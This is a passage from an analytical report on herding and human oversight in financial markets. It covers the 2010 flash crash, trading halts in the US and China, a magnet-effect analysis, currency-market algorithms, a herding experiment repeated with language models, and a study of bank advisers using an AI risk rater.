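The fund company's order may not have been the only cause. In 2015 American authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of adding to the selling pressure that day with large sell orders he meant to cancel. He later pleaded guilty to spoofing, the offence of placing such orders, though it remains unclear how much he contributed to the crash.

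### What the fast traders did

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found no sign in *The Flash Crash* (2017) that the fast firms' systems behaved abnormally in the crash or that their owners stepped in. They had records of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before, from more than 15,000 accounts. They looked for accounts that bought and sold all day but held little, with an average end-of-day position of no more than 5% of what the account had traded. They called the 16 busiest of these High Frequency Traders and the rest Market Makers.

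The High Frequency Traders accounted for 34% of trading volume on the earlier days and 29% on 6 May. Yet their combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts, and those of the Market Makers never exceeded 1,500. In the minutes before the crash, longer-term sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than longer-term buyers bought. Most of the excess went to arbitrageurs and similar traders, who could sell shares while buying futures.

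Kirilenko and colleagues then compared the fast traders' holdings with the price, second by second. On the three earlier days, these traders tended to buy as the price rose and sell as it fell, and the pattern reversed after about ten seconds. During the crash, this relationship stayed the same for the fast traders but changed for the slower Market Makers, who kept the contracts they had bought early in the decline until after the pause.

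The fast traders do not seem to have panicked, but their usual behaviour still did harm. A system that sells whenever its holdings approach a limit is harmless while others are ready to buy. On 6 May all the fast firms approached their limits together, and their selling pushed the price down. In a 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that fast traders had not caused the crash but had contributed to it by demanding to trade immediately, ahead of others. The published version puts more weight on the finding that their behaviour did not change. These statements are compatible, because the same behaviour can come to have a worse effect on the market.

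The data cover only completed trades, not orders that traders cancelled or never placed, so they can't show which firms withdrew their bids in the last seconds before the pause.

### Individual shares and the decision to come back

The E-mini began to recover at 2:45 p.m., but many individual shares kept falling. CME Group, which owns the futures exchange, notes that these included Procter & Gamble, 3M and the consulting firm Accenture. At their lowest, Procter & Gamble was down about 36% and 3M about 18%, according to the SEC, although the Dow closed only 3.2% down. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.

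Firms that normally offer to buy and sell shares had programmed their systems to stop if prices moved too far, so that traders and risk managers could look at the market before going on. Human oversight was working as intended. CFTC and SEC staff asked the firms what their people had considered. Some suspected that the price data were wrong. Others worried about losses, position limits or whether their computers could handle the volume. Several feared that prices were falling everywhere because of a catastrophe they had not yet heard about.

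Staff had good reason to worry that an exchange might cancel their trades. If a firm bought 1,000 shares at $10 each, a few minutes after they had been worth $40, and soon sold them at $35, it would make $25,000. But if the exchange later cancelled the purchase as an obvious error and let the sale stand, the firm would have sold 1,000 shares that it did not own. Buying them back at $40 would leave it with a $5,000 loss. The exchanges cancelled trades that were 60% or more away from the earlier price, but they chose that threshold only after the market had closed.

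After their reviews, some firms offered worse prices or smaller quantities, and a significant number withdrew. A few went back to trading by hand but could keep up with only some of the stocks they usually traded, because volume had risen almost tenfold. With the normal bids gone, some customers' orders to sell at any price reached stub quotes, which are placeholder bids as low as a penny that market makers post when they do not want to trade.

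Most of this looks like common-cause correlation rather than herding. The firms had similar price limits, saw the same fall and worried about the same cancellations. The CFTC and SEC staff do not show that any firm left because it saw a rival leave. Staff at the firms who inferred a catastrophe from the fall in prices were closer to herding, because other people's selling had changed their view. In either case, the firms' reviews could each be prudent and together leave a share with no buyers.

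A pause by an exchange also differs from a pause by one firm because it stops everyone from trading. While the E-mini was closed, nobody could sell, and every buyer knew that the others would return in five seconds. When a firm paused its own system, prices kept moving while its staff deliberated. The firm also did not know when its rivals would return, and the first firm back would have to buy from all the waiting sellers by itself.

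The comparison is imperfect because the E-mini was a single contract traded on one exchange, while thousands of shares and funds traded on many exchanges, and most of them did not collapse. The CFTC and SEC staff found that over 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 were traded within 10% of their 2:40 price. The staff relied on interviews to learn why firms paused, and did not publish a log of when each firm paused and returned. Without that log, nobody can say how many of the absurd prices better human decisions would have prevented. Systems that kept trading on bad data might have done worse.

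### August 2015: more than a thousand short pauses

After the flash crash, the SEC approved a rule that pauses trading in a single share or fund on all exchanges at once. The rule, called limit-up/limit-down, lets a security trade only within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. If the security stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. A separate market-wide rule stops all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below its previous close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A 20% fall ends the day's trading.

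In *US Equity Market Structure*, Novick, De Jesus and colleagues (2015) describe 24 August 2015 as the first real test of these reforms. They worked for BlackRock, a large provider of exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which are funds whose shares trade on an exchange. ETFs had the most trouble of any product that day.

Chinese shares had fallen steeply before that Monday. Before the New York market opened at 9:30, the most actively traded ETF that follows the S&P 500 was already down more than 5%, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015). The E-mini had fallen 5%, the most its exchange allowed at that hour, so its price could no longer show how much further traders expected shares to drop.

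The S&P 500 did not fall 7%, so the market-wide halt never applied, but trading in individual securities paused 1,278 times. The Trade attributes these pauses to 327 exchange-traded products, mostly ETFs, though the 1,278 probably includes pauses in ordinary shares too. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* reports an estimate, cited by SEC commissioner Luis Aguilar, of more than 1,000 ETF pauses, about 85% of the day's total. If 327 products account for those, each paused about three times on average.

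ETFs depend on traders who can compare a fund's price with the value of what it owns. If a fund holds shares worth $100 and its own price drops to $90, a trader can buy the fund, sell the shares it holds and keep the difference. This brings the prices back together, but only if both the fund and its holdings are trading. On 24 August, staff at the New York Stock Exchange were still opening trading in some shares by hand after 9:30. A trader who saw the fund at $90 could not be sure that its holdings were still worth $100, and might be unable to sell them. Even if the shares were trading, the fund might be in a five-minute pause. The SEC staff found that about one in five exchange-traded products fell by 20% or more at some point that day, compared with about one in twenty company shares.

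The rule pauses trading only in securities that have already moved sharply, so pauses and bad prices would coincide even if the pauses helped. Their coincidence therefore does not show that the pauses caused these falls. A better test would compare funds that just reached the edge of their band with similar funds that just missed it. However, the more than a thousand separate pauses that day were not enough to keep the prices of funds close to the value of their holdings.

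### China in January 2016 and New York in March 2020

China introduced a market-wide halt on 1 January 2016 and abandoned it after four trading days. A 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes. A 7% fall closed the market for the rest of the day.

On Monday 4 January, the first day of trading under the rule, the index reached the 5% threshold soon after 1 p.m. When trading resumed, it reached 7% in six or seven minutes. On Thursday the index fell 5% within about a quarter of an hour of opening. After the 15-minute halt, it hit 7% in about two minutes, so the market closed after less than 15 minutes of trading. That evening the China Securities Regulatory Commission suspended the rule. It said that the halts were not the main reason for the fall, but that they had drawn prices towards the thresholds and done more harm than good.

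Share prices rose on Friday, but that does not prove the regulator right. Early in the week, investors had a separate reason to sell because a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. On Thursday the regulator also announced new limits on those sales, so the halt was not the only thing that changed before Friday.

American exchanges used their market-wide halt four times in March 2020, as investors reacted to the COVID-19 pandemic.

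| Date | Start of the 15-minute halt | S&P 500 change by the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −5.2% |

The index never reached the second threshold at 13%, although it came close on 16 March. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended and had calmed the market, but its members helped to run the system they were judging. The S&P 500 also closed below the 7% threshold on three of the four days. This doesn't mean the halts failed, because a pause can't reverse a pandemic's effect on what companies are worth. The halts might have helped investors reach the new price with fewer forced sales, but we can't tell from closing prices whether they did.

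### Does the prospect of a halt make people sell sooner?

The Chinese regulator was describing what economists call the magnet effect, in which traders sell sooner because a halt is near. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, shows how it could arise even among perfectly rational investors. As MIT Sloan explains, the paper compares the same simulated market with and without a halt, which nobody can do with a real market.

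The model has optimistic and pessimistic investors, and the optimists borrow to buy more shares. Suppose an optimist has $100 of her own, borrows another $100 and holds $200 of shares. While the market is open, she can sell a few shares each time the price drops and repay part of the loan. If trading stops, she cannot sell, and a fall of more than half before it resumes would leave her unable to repay. Investors in the model will not accept any chance of ruin, so she has to clear the debt before the halt begins.

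When the price reaches the threshold for a halt, only pessimists are left to buy a seller's shares, and they will pay less. Investors can anticipate this, so the price drops faster as it nears the threshold. The halt makes the market more volatile and more likely to reach the threshold, though it also narrows the day's price range by cutting off the largest falls.

This model assumes that investors make no mistakes and, in its basic version, that the market stays closed once it has stopped. It therefore leaves out the main benefits that a pause might bring, such as time to check faulty data or find new buyers. It describes China's 7% threshold better than a 15-minute halt in New York, because few borrowers would face ruin within 15 minutes.

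Testing for the effect is difficult because a price close to a threshold is likely to reach it anyway. If the price wanders without any trend, the chance that it will touch a threshold at distance d below it is

2Φ(−d/s),

where s is the standard deviation of the price change over the remaining time and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose s is 2.15%. The chance is about 35% when the threshold is 2% away and 64% when it is 1% away, with no magnet effect at all. If traders hurry to sell and raise s by a quarter, the second figure becomes 71%. The magnet effect is the extra 7 points, not the rise from 35% to 64%.

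The same formula suggests that much of the difference between China's experience and New York's could come from the spacing of the thresholds, which casts some doubt on the lesson many people drew from China. On a day with an s of 4%, an index that has just fallen 5% has about a 62% chance of falling another 2 points, while one that has just fallen 7% has about a 13% chance of falling another 6. The spacing doesn't explain the speed of China's second fall as easily, so that speed is better evidence for the magnet effect than the fact that the market reached 7%.

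Findings from other markets differ. *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Cho, Russell, Tiao and Tsay, 2003) studied the Taiwan Stock Exchange, where no share could move more than 7% from its previous close in a day. Prices rose faster as they approached the upper limit, but there was only weak evidence that they fell faster as they approached the lower limit, which is the one that matters in a crash.

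Goldstein and Kavajecz (2004), in *Trading Strategies during Circuit Breakers and Extreme Market Movements*, found that traders in New York hurried to trade before a market-wide halt on 27 October 1997. The exchange halted trading for half an hour when the Dow had fallen 350 points. After trading resumed, the Dow took less than 25 minutes to fall another 200 points to the next threshold, which ended trading for the day. This evidence is strong but covers only one afternoon.

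By contrast, Abad and Pascual (2007), in *On the Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, found that Spanish shares near a limit were not especially likely to hit it, and that those that came close without reaching it tended to drift back. Arak and Cook (1997), in *Do Daily Price Limits Act as Magnets?*, found that prices of American Treasury bond futures also tended to move slightly away from their limits.

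Different trading rules may explain part of the disagreement. A Taiwanese investor who waited too long might be unable to sell until the next day. In Spain, a share that reached its limit went into an auction for a few minutes and then resumed normal trading, so investors had less to gain from selling first. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on only a few markets, and no study has varied the length of a halt while holding everything else constant.

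### Designing a pause

A pause works best when it covers everything people trade together. The E-mini had the advantage of trading on only one exchange. On 6 May 2010 the New York Stock Exchange also slowed trading in some falling shares so that its staff could find buyers, but orders could still go to other exchanges, which kept trading. The CFTC and SEC staff did not think this played a dominant role in the crash. Still, after August 2015 the exchanges agreed that no venue would resume trading in a paused security until its main exchange had reopened it. That helps with a single fund but does not ensure that the fund and its holdings reopen together.

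The right length for a halt depends on who is supposed to use the time. A few seconds are enough for software to send new orders to an auction. A risk manager who has to check data, call a lender and get approval to buy may need the full 15 minutes. Closing the market for the rest of the day gives people more time to think, but also the strongest reason to sell beforehand. A halt that ends at a known time, with the next threshold far away, should create less of a rush to sell.

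People also need new information during a halt. Before an auction, an exchange can publish the price at which shares would trade on the orders received so far, and how many buyers or sellers are still unmatched. On 24 August 2015, the New York Stock Exchange used an emergency rule that let it open shares without publishing the usual advance indications of their prices. The rule was meant to speed up the opening, but it left ETF traders with less information when they needed it, and the exchange dropped the rule in 2016. After the flash crash, exchanges also set clearer rules on when they would cancel trades, which removed one of the reasons staff had given for staying out of the market.

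Firms could do more to plan for their own pauses, which regulators' halts do not replace. A firm might decide in advance that, after a pause, its system will resume with bids a tenth of the usual size unless somebody finds a fault. Its staff would then not have to choose within minutes between trading as normal and not trading at all. If many firms did this, a share would keep some buyers while people worked out what had happened. Firms rarely publish such settings, so it is hard to know how many already use them.

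## Do people or machines act more alike? Trading data and laboratory experiments

In the episodes described so far, prices, news and trading rules were all changing at once, so it was hard to tell whether people or their systems acted more alike. Laboratory experiments and trading records from ordinary days make the comparison easier. In currency markets, computers' orders were probably more alike than people's. In a laboratory trading game, however, language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text) acted on their own information more often than finance professionals did. Both findings can be right, because traders can make the same mistake without copying one another.

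### Who trades with whom in currency markets

*Rise of the Machines* (Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues, 2014) studied Electronic Broking Services (EBS), the main electronic market on which banks traded euros, dollars and yen. EBS records show whether a person or a computer entered each order. Computers began trading there in late 2003. By the end of 2007, a computer was on at least one side of nearly 60% of euro-dollar and dollar-yen trading, and about 80% of euro-yen trading.

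Nobody outside the firms could see what the computers were programmed to do, so Chaboud and colleagues inferred it from who traded with whom. If all the computers are placing orders to buy euros at the same moment, they can only buy from people. Computers with similar strategies should therefore trade with each other less often than expected by chance.

EBS did not distinguish between people and computers when it matched orders. If computers posted 20% of the prices on offer and sent 30% of the orders that accepted a price, they would be on both sides of 6% of trades by chance alone. The right-hand column shows what happens if they trade with each other only half as often.

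| Who posts the price, who accepts it | By chance | Computers trade with each other half as often |
|---|---|---|
| Person, person | 56% | 53% |
| Computer, person | 14% | 17% |
| Person, computer | 24% | 27% |
| Computer, computer | 6% | 3% |

In the first column, computers and people both accept four times as many prices from people as from computers (24/6 and 56/14). Chaboud and colleagues divide the computers' ratio by the people's ratio and call the result R. R is 1 in the first column, the value expected when traders meet by chance. In the second column, it is (27/3) / (53/17), or about 2.9.

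In the actual data, R was typically well above 1 for all three currency pairs, whether measured by the minute, over five minutes or by the day. The daily figure was above 1 on more than 95% of days. R may understate how similar the computers' strategies were, because it cannot be calculated for periods when computers never traded with each other, and their strategies may have been most alike in some of those periods.

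Chaboud and colleagues acknowledge a problem with this measure. In the right-hand column, people also trade with each other less than chance predicts, so a high R could mean that people had similar strategies and computers took the other side. Chaboud and colleagues think this is less likely, because people did most of the trading and traders reported that the early computers used only a few strategies. Their argument seems reasonable, but it relies on knowledge of the market and not on R.

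One of the most common early strategies was triangular arbitrage, which exploits temporarily inconsistent exchange rates. If a euro costs $1.40 and a dollar costs 110 yen, a euro should cost 154 yen. If it briefly costs 153.90 yen, a trader can change $1 million into yen, the yen into euros and the euros back into dollars, and make about $650 before costs. Every computer that looks for such gaps will buy euros with yen at the same time. R was highest for the euro and the yen, which fits this explanation.

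This is common-cause correlation, which did some good here because the computers' orders closed the gap. Arbitrage opportunities worth at least 0.01% existed about 0.5% of the time in 2003 and 2004 but only 0.03% of the time in 2007. Chaboud and colleagues estimate that a typical increase in the similarity of computer trading reduced the time when arbitrage was possible by about 1.5 seconds per minute.

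They also looked for signs that similar computer orders pushed prices too far. If so, a price that had jumped in one five-second interval should tend to fall back in the next. More computer trading made successive price changes less predictable, which suggests fewer such overreactions. The similarity of computer trading had no statistically significant effect in any of the three currency pairs. These estimates assume that trading affected prices in the same way in both halves of the period, which is difficult to test.

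Chaboud and colleagues conclude that the correlation did no harm on average. But serious harm on a single afternoon may barely change an average over more than a thousand days. In the flash crash, for example, fast traders' usual behavior did harm.

The study also does not compare trading with and without human oversight. It counted an order as a computer's if software sent it to EBS, even if a person was watching the software. Chaboud and colleagues note that people still monitored many of the slower algorithms. The results show that computers' orders can be alike despite some human supervision, but not how much more alike they would have been without it.

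### Funds run by models and funds run by people

Fund managers have more time to think than currency traders, so human judgement might make more difference in fund management. Most comparisons between funds that follow systematic rules and funds that rely on managers' discretion concern returns. According to CFA Institute's *Bridging the Fundamental Quant Divide* (2022), Harvey, Rattray, Sinclair and van Hemert found little difference in performance between the two kinds of hedge fund from 1996 to 2014.

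In her working paper *Man vs. Machine*, Abis compared quantitative and discretionary American equity mutual funds from 2000 to 2017. The quantitative funds did better in normal times but worse in recessions. For them to lag as a group, many must share a weakness. The weakness can't be identified from returns alone; it might be a shared model, or a preference for companies that suffer in recessions, which a human manager could also have.

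A report quoted in Institutional Investor's *What Quant and Discretionary Strategies Have in Common* found that correlations among systematic investors had been as low as those among discretionary ones, and rejected the idea that all quantitative funds trade on the same signals. This conclusion helps anyone who sells quantitative funds, so it deserves some caution.

Two funds can collapse together even if their correlation over many years is low and accurately measured. Suppose that their daily returns have a correlation of 0.1 for ten years, except on five days when the correlation is 0.9 and the typical move is five times as large. The correlation over the full ten years is still only about 0.14. An investor who saw that number in July 2007 would have had little warning of the joint losses in August.

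*Mimicking Finance* (Cohen, Lu and Nguyen, 2026) used machine learning to predict the direction of mutual fund managers' trades from their past behaviour, and was right 71% of the time. This suggests that much of what looks like judgement is routine. It doesn't show that managers act alike, because one may predictably buy what another predictably sells. If much of their judgement is routine, a manager who reviews a model's trades might bring mainly her own habits to the job. That could still reduce herding if her habits led to different decisions from those of the model and of managers elsewhere.

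In March 2020, the New York Stock Exchange closed its trading floor because of COVID-19 while electronic trading continued, which came closer to an experiment on the value of human traders. *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, by Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch, found that the closure raised trading costs, volatility and pricing errors. This is good evidence that floor traders were useful, but it concerns market quality, not herding. A floor trader who knows which investor might buy a large block of shares can improve the price of that block even if she has the same view of the market as her colleagues.

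### Finance professionals in a laboratory market

Trading records rarely show what a trader privately knew, so they can't show whether she ignored it. Experimenters can get around this by supplying the information themselves. Cipriani and Guarino (2009), in *An Experiment with Financial Market Professionals*, recruited 32 employees of financial institutions in London and divided them into groups of eight. The members of each group took turns trading an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each trader received a private signal, white for 100 or blue for 0, that was right 70% of the time.

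All participants could see the earlier trades. In every period, each participant stated what they would do with a white signal and with a blue one, and a computer then chose who would trade. The experimenters could therefore see directly when a participant ignored the signal by choosing to buy in either case.

In the first version of the game, the price changed after each trade to reflect the information that trade revealed. It started at 50, then rose to 70 after one purchase and to about 84 after two. A trader who saw one purchase and then received a blue signal had one piece of evidence in each direction, so the asset was worth 50 to her and she should have sold at 70. A trader in this version does best to follow her own signal regardless of the earlier trades, as long as the earlier traders followed theirs.

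The second version made imitation profitable. The price was set as if there were only a 15% chance that something had happened to change the asset's value, so it barely responded to trades. Participants who received signals knew that something had happened. After two purchases the price was only about 58, but by the formulas in Hansen and Lee the asset was worth about 69 even to a trader with a bad signal, so she should have bought like everyone else.

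The professionals planned to follow both signals in 46% of decisions in the first version and 51% in the second. They planned to make the same trade whichever signal they received in 19% and 12% of decisions, respectively. These decisions count as cascades, but their share overstates herding because it includes decisions by contrarians, who buy when others have been selling or the reverse. Cipriani and Guarino report that participants seldom herded in the first version, and some were contrarian instead. In the second version they herded more often, though less than the theory predicts, and contrarian behaviour disappeared.

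So these professionals did not have a strong urge to follow a crowd, at least in a laboratory with small stakes. The experiment left out most of the pressures that might cause human overseers to act alike. Participants had no boss to answer to, no clients asking for their money back, and no risk of losing a job for being the only one who was wrong.

Experience may also matter. In *Information Cascades*, Alevy, Haigh and List compared traders from the Chicago Board of Trade with students over more than 1,500 decisions. The traders were better at judging how reliable the public information was, and their cascades formed quite differently. A reviewer who knows when other firms' actions are worth copying is more useful than one who always or never copies them.

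### The same game with language models

Hansen and Lee repeated the London experiment with language models in place of people. They used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro. In each session, eight copies of one model played the eight traders. Each copy received the instructions, the current price, the earlier trades, and its own previous decisions and reasons.

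| Planned response to the two signals | People, first version | Models, first version | People, second version | Models, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow both signals | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% |
| Follow one signal and not trade on the other | 19.6% | 29.5% | 20.1% | 2.6% |
| Make the same trade on either signal | 19.0% | 9.4% | 12.0% | 0% |
| Not trade on either signal | 12.3% | 0.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
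| Trade against both signals | 3.4% | 0% | under 1% | 0% |

In the first version, the models differed widely. Llama 3 followed both signals in 98% of decisions and Claude 3.7 in 71%, but Nova Pro and Claude 3.5 did so in only 38% and 37%, less often than the people. The models differed more from one another than the average model did from the average person, so generalizing from these four to all language models is risky.

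None of the models herded in either version. All their cascades in the first version were contrarian. Their explanations suggest this was because they usually estimated the asset's value from the signal alone, as 70 for a white signal and 30 for a blue one, whatever had happened before.

In one session, the price had fallen to 15.52 after several sales. One copy planned to buy even with a bad (blue) signal, because its estimate of 30 was still above the price. But the low price already reflected earlier traders' bad signals. That price and another bad signal together implied a value of about 7, so the copy should have sold.

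In the second version, the models followed both signals 97% of the time, which makes the same neglect of earlier trades look like good judgement. Hansen and Lee call these decisions rational, but following others would have been more profitable in over a third of them. They also ran a third version with a fixed price, which resembles the cascade described at the start of this report. There, the models followed their own signals in more than 99% of decisions, although herding would have paid in 38%.

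This costs the individual trader money but can help later traders, who can still learn from her trades. If loan officers at different banks tended to copy each other, a model that judged each borrower without regard to other banks' decisions could supply the independent opinion that human oversight is supposed to provide.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The people played for real money, while the models' payoffs were only words in a prompt. Changing these payoffs from nothing to a million pounds a unit made little difference to the models' decisions. The original study, or others like it, may also have been in the models' training data. And each model faced only four price histories in each version, so its hundreds of decisions were not independent tests.

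The models are also old. Their developers released them in 2024 and early 2025 and have since replaced them with much more capable ones. A newer model might work out what the earlier trades imply, and so make fewer contrarian mistakes and perhaps herd when herding is profitable. The human results are not outdated in the same way, but nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with professionals who use AI in their daily work.

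### Telling the models when to follow

A firm that uses a language model to trade would probably change the model's default behaviour. Hansen and Lee tried several instructions to see which would make the models herd. In separate tests, they described the model as a professional trader trained to maximise the firm's profit, a robo-adviser, a perfectly rational agent, or a typical human driven partly by greed and fear. None of these roles made much difference. The explanations suggest that the models did not take their roles into account.

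The results changed when Hansen and Lee told the models exactly when the theory recommends following the crowd. In the second version of the game, herding rose from zero to 47% of decisions. The models' average payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. With a fixed price, they took most opportunities to herd profitably, though they also herded in some cases where they should not have.

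Herding would also have been optimal more often in the second version, in 82% of decisions rather than 37%. This is probably because traders who follow the crowd add more trades in the same direction, so the next trader sees an even more one-sided history. A small change to each trader's instructions can therefore have a larger effect on the group.

The test is somewhat artificial because the experimenters knew the right answer and put it in the prompt. A firm does not know when other traders are well informed, so it cannot give its model that information. It might instead tell the model to pay attention to market trends, and several firms might do this without knowing that the others had. The person who writes such an instruction has more influence over herding than someone who later approves trades one by one, and writes it before there is any unusual trading to notice.

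### How copies can be wrong together without imitation

Another of Hansen and Lee's tests shows most clearly how copies of a model can rarely imitate each other and still make the same mistake. When they changed the signal colours to green for good and red for bad, the average results hardly changed. They then reversed the colours, so that red meant the asset was probably worth 100 and green meant it was probably worth 0. The instructions explained this, but Claude 3.5 got every decision wrong. Its copies planned to sell on the good signal and buy on the bad one.

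In the first version of the game, this would push the price far from the asset's value. Suppose the asset is worth 100 and six of the eight traders receive good signals. The price ends at about 97 if all eight follow their signals, but at about 3 if they all do the opposite. The copies don't need to observe one another for this to happen. The standard measure of herding would be zero because each copy is using its own signal, even though they all misread their signals in the same way.

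The other models reacted differently. Nova Pro mostly followed the signals correctly, while Llama 3 sometimes remained optimistic when the signal was bad. Claude 3.7, the most advanced of the four, behaved much as it had before. The mistake would therefore have done less damage in a market with all four models than in one with eight copies of Claude 3.5. Later models may well not make this mistake, but a new model can have a different weakness, which all its copies will share. Hansen and Lee expect reversed colours to confuse people too, but they did not test this, so we don't know whether people's mistakes would have been as uniform.

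Copies of a model can also be wrong together in a simpler way, which the experiment excludes by giving each trader a separate signal. In a real market, eight firms might give the same company report to the same model and ask whether to buy. If the model misreads the report, all eight firms are wrong, like the lenders that shared a model in the earlier example. Yet by the experiment's definition, every firm has followed its private information.

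For this reason, Hansen and Lee's suggestion that AI might make traders' reactions more varied does not follow from their main results. The variety in the game came mostly from the signals the experimenters handed out. Hansen and Lee also cite del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes, who found that language models' answers in price-forecasting experiments varied less than people's, and Lee, Seo and colleagues, who found that language models tend to prefer shares in large companies. If several models share this preference, switching providers won't remove it. Spiro's finding that the forecasting errors of models from three companies were highly correlated also suggests that different providers' models behave alike, though the reservations already given about how he measured the correlation still apply.

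Other kinds of software may behave differently from language models, especially when each trader's best choice depends on what others do, as with withdrawals from an investment fund. Suppose that 100 investors each have $100 in a fund, which pays those who leave the full $100 but loses 5% on any assets it sells to raise the money. If 40 investors leave, each of the 60 who remain has about $96. If 80 leave, the remaining 20 have about $79 each. An investor who expects others to leave therefore has a reason to leave too, even if the fund's assets are sound.

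Anand, Kazinnik, Leonello and Panetti simulated AI investors in a fund of this kind. Algorithms that learned from experience redeemed their shares together, while language models diverged. Learning algorithms don't need to imitate each other to act alike, because those that receive the same rewards can arrive at the same rule. The result suggests that evidence about language models is not a reason for reassurance about the trading systems most funds use, which are not language models.

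In the test with reversed colours, a human reviewer who read the instructions could have caught every one of Claude 3.5's wrong trades. But a reviewer who only glanced at the screen for green and red might have approved them all, and reviewers at other firms might have done the same.

An experiment could measure how much independence reviewers lose when they see a model's answer before deciding. Professionals and models would read the same company reports, instead of receiving ready-made signals. Some professionals would record their decisions before seeing the model's answer, and others would see it first. Researchers would then compare the two groups' errors. Repeating the test with several models would show whether the loss is smaller when firms use different ones.

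## Investment advice: human advisers between the algorithm and the client

In automated investment advice, software often produces a recommendation, an adviser accepts or changes it, and the client decides whether to act on it. Advisers who disagree with the model can make clients' portfolios more varied, but only if the bank passes on each adviser's own version. Clients also add variety when they ignore the advice, so a trusted adviser can make their decisions more alike by persuading them to follow it. Advisers also affect when clients trade, because they can calm them in a falling market or call them all on the same morning.

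### What bankers did with an AI's risk ratings

*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) followed advice from an algorithm through human advisers to clients at one of Germany's largest savings banks. The bank was considering a new product that would let customers invest in personal loans, which can pay more than other fixed-income investments but may default. The researchers trained a neural network on about 1.06 million past loans, using seven facts about each, such as the borrower's income and the interest rate. In tests on other loans, its predictions of whether the borrower would default were correct 73% of the time.

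Twenty-seven experienced bankers each judged ten loans from a set of 24 in September 2021. They rated each loan's risk on a seven-step scale and recommended for or against investing. They then saw an AI's risk rating and made both judgements again. Two of each banker's recommendations were chosen at random, and the banker earned €10 for each one that proved correct.

The bankers moved towards the AI after seeing its ratings, but 30% of their final recommendations still differed from the AI's. They were 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI, which could be due to chance. Since advice to invest or not is either right or wrong, every disagreement corrected an error or introduced one. The two figures therefore imply that the bankers corrected the AI in about 13.5% of cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in about 16.5%. If the AI was right 70% of the time, the correlation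 between its errors and a banker's was about 0.3, compared with the illustrative 0.8 used earlier for overseers anchored on a model.

That is encouraging, though the benefit to a market would also depend on whether different bankers made the same new errors. The study's design probably helped too. The bankers formed their own view first, and Yang and colleagues withheld the AI's recommendation on whether to invest so that bankers would think about the risk rather than simply accept it. Advisers who start from a finished recommendation might disagree with it much less often.

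### One version for every customer

Customers did not see the variety in the bankers' advice. For the second stage, Yang and colleagues picked ten of the loans and used the advice that bankers working with the AI had given most often for each one. The bank had insisted that everyone in the same group get identical advice, because customers might be unhappy to learn that others had been told something different. The bankers' most common advice differed from the AI's on two loans, and both sets of recommendations were right on seven of the ten.

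That autumn, research assistants recruited 137 customers in two branches, and 130 gave usable answers. For each loan, customers had €100 to invest or keep. They decided once without advice and once with it, knowing that at least one in ten of them would receive the real outcome of one decision. The researchers told 45 customers that the advice came from an AI, 42 that it came from a banker working with an AI, and 43 that it came from a banker. The last two groups received the same advice.

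The AI and the bankers gave identical advice on four of the ten loans. Customers followed that advice in 79% of decisions when they knew that a banker had worked with the AI, and in 68% when they thought it came from the AI alone. Across all ten loans, Yang and colleagues estimated the gap at 15.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 6.5 to 24.5), after adjusting for differences in the advice and the customers. The gap was 21 points for the riskier loans and 9 points for the safer ones, though the 9-point gap is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

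Customers who believed the banker had worked alone followed the advice about as often as those who knew about the AI. They seem to have responded to the presence of a person rather than to the idea that a banker and an AI would do better together. Yang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from an online experiment with 100 participants, who all received the same advice and were told it was right about 70% of the time. The researchers attribute most of the effect to emotional trust in the source.

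This trust helped customers because the advice was reasonably good. Yang and colleagues estimate that payoffs were about 45% higher when customers knew a banker was involved, although they measured payoffs on a logarithmic scale, which gives extra weight to large losses. They warn that the same trust could hurt customers if the AI were unreliable.

Yang and colleagues' results suggest that a trusted banker can make clients' mistakes more correlated, although the study did not measure herding. Suppose that advice is right 70% of the time and that each client is equally likely to follow it whether it is right or wrong. The rates from the four loans with identical advice then give these results.

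| | AI alone | Banker involved |
|---|---|---|
| Clients who follow the advice | 68% | 79% |
| Error rate of a typical client | 43% | 38% |
| Clients who are wrong when the advice is wrong | 68% | 79% |
| Correlation between two clients' errors | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Effective number of independent clients, at most | 8.7 | 3.3 |

The typical client makes fewer mistakes, but when the advice fails, more clients are wrong at the same time. Their errors are correlated because they have a common cause, the advice, rather than because of herding. A regulator who checked only how well clients had done would see the improvement and miss the correlation.

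The result would be different if each client had a separate banker who gave their own advice. Suppose each banker agreed with the AI 70% of the time and clients still followed their banker 79% of the time. Only about 62% of clients would then do what the AI recommended, compared with 68% when no banker was involved. So the same bankers could make clients' choices more or less alike, depending on whether the bank standardised their advice. Banks have good reasons to standardise, including fairness and fewer complaints, which may be why human involvement adds less variety in practice than the bankers' disagreements would suggest.

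### When the power to adjust makes people accept the algorithm

Human control can also make people more willing to use an algorithm. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 participants to predict other people's scores on a maths test from short profiles. Participants could take an estimate from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers made the two estimates almost identical and told participants that both sources were equally accurate on average. Participants chose the model's estimate 66% of the time when they had to accept it unchanged, and this share rose by 7 percentage points when they could adjust it.

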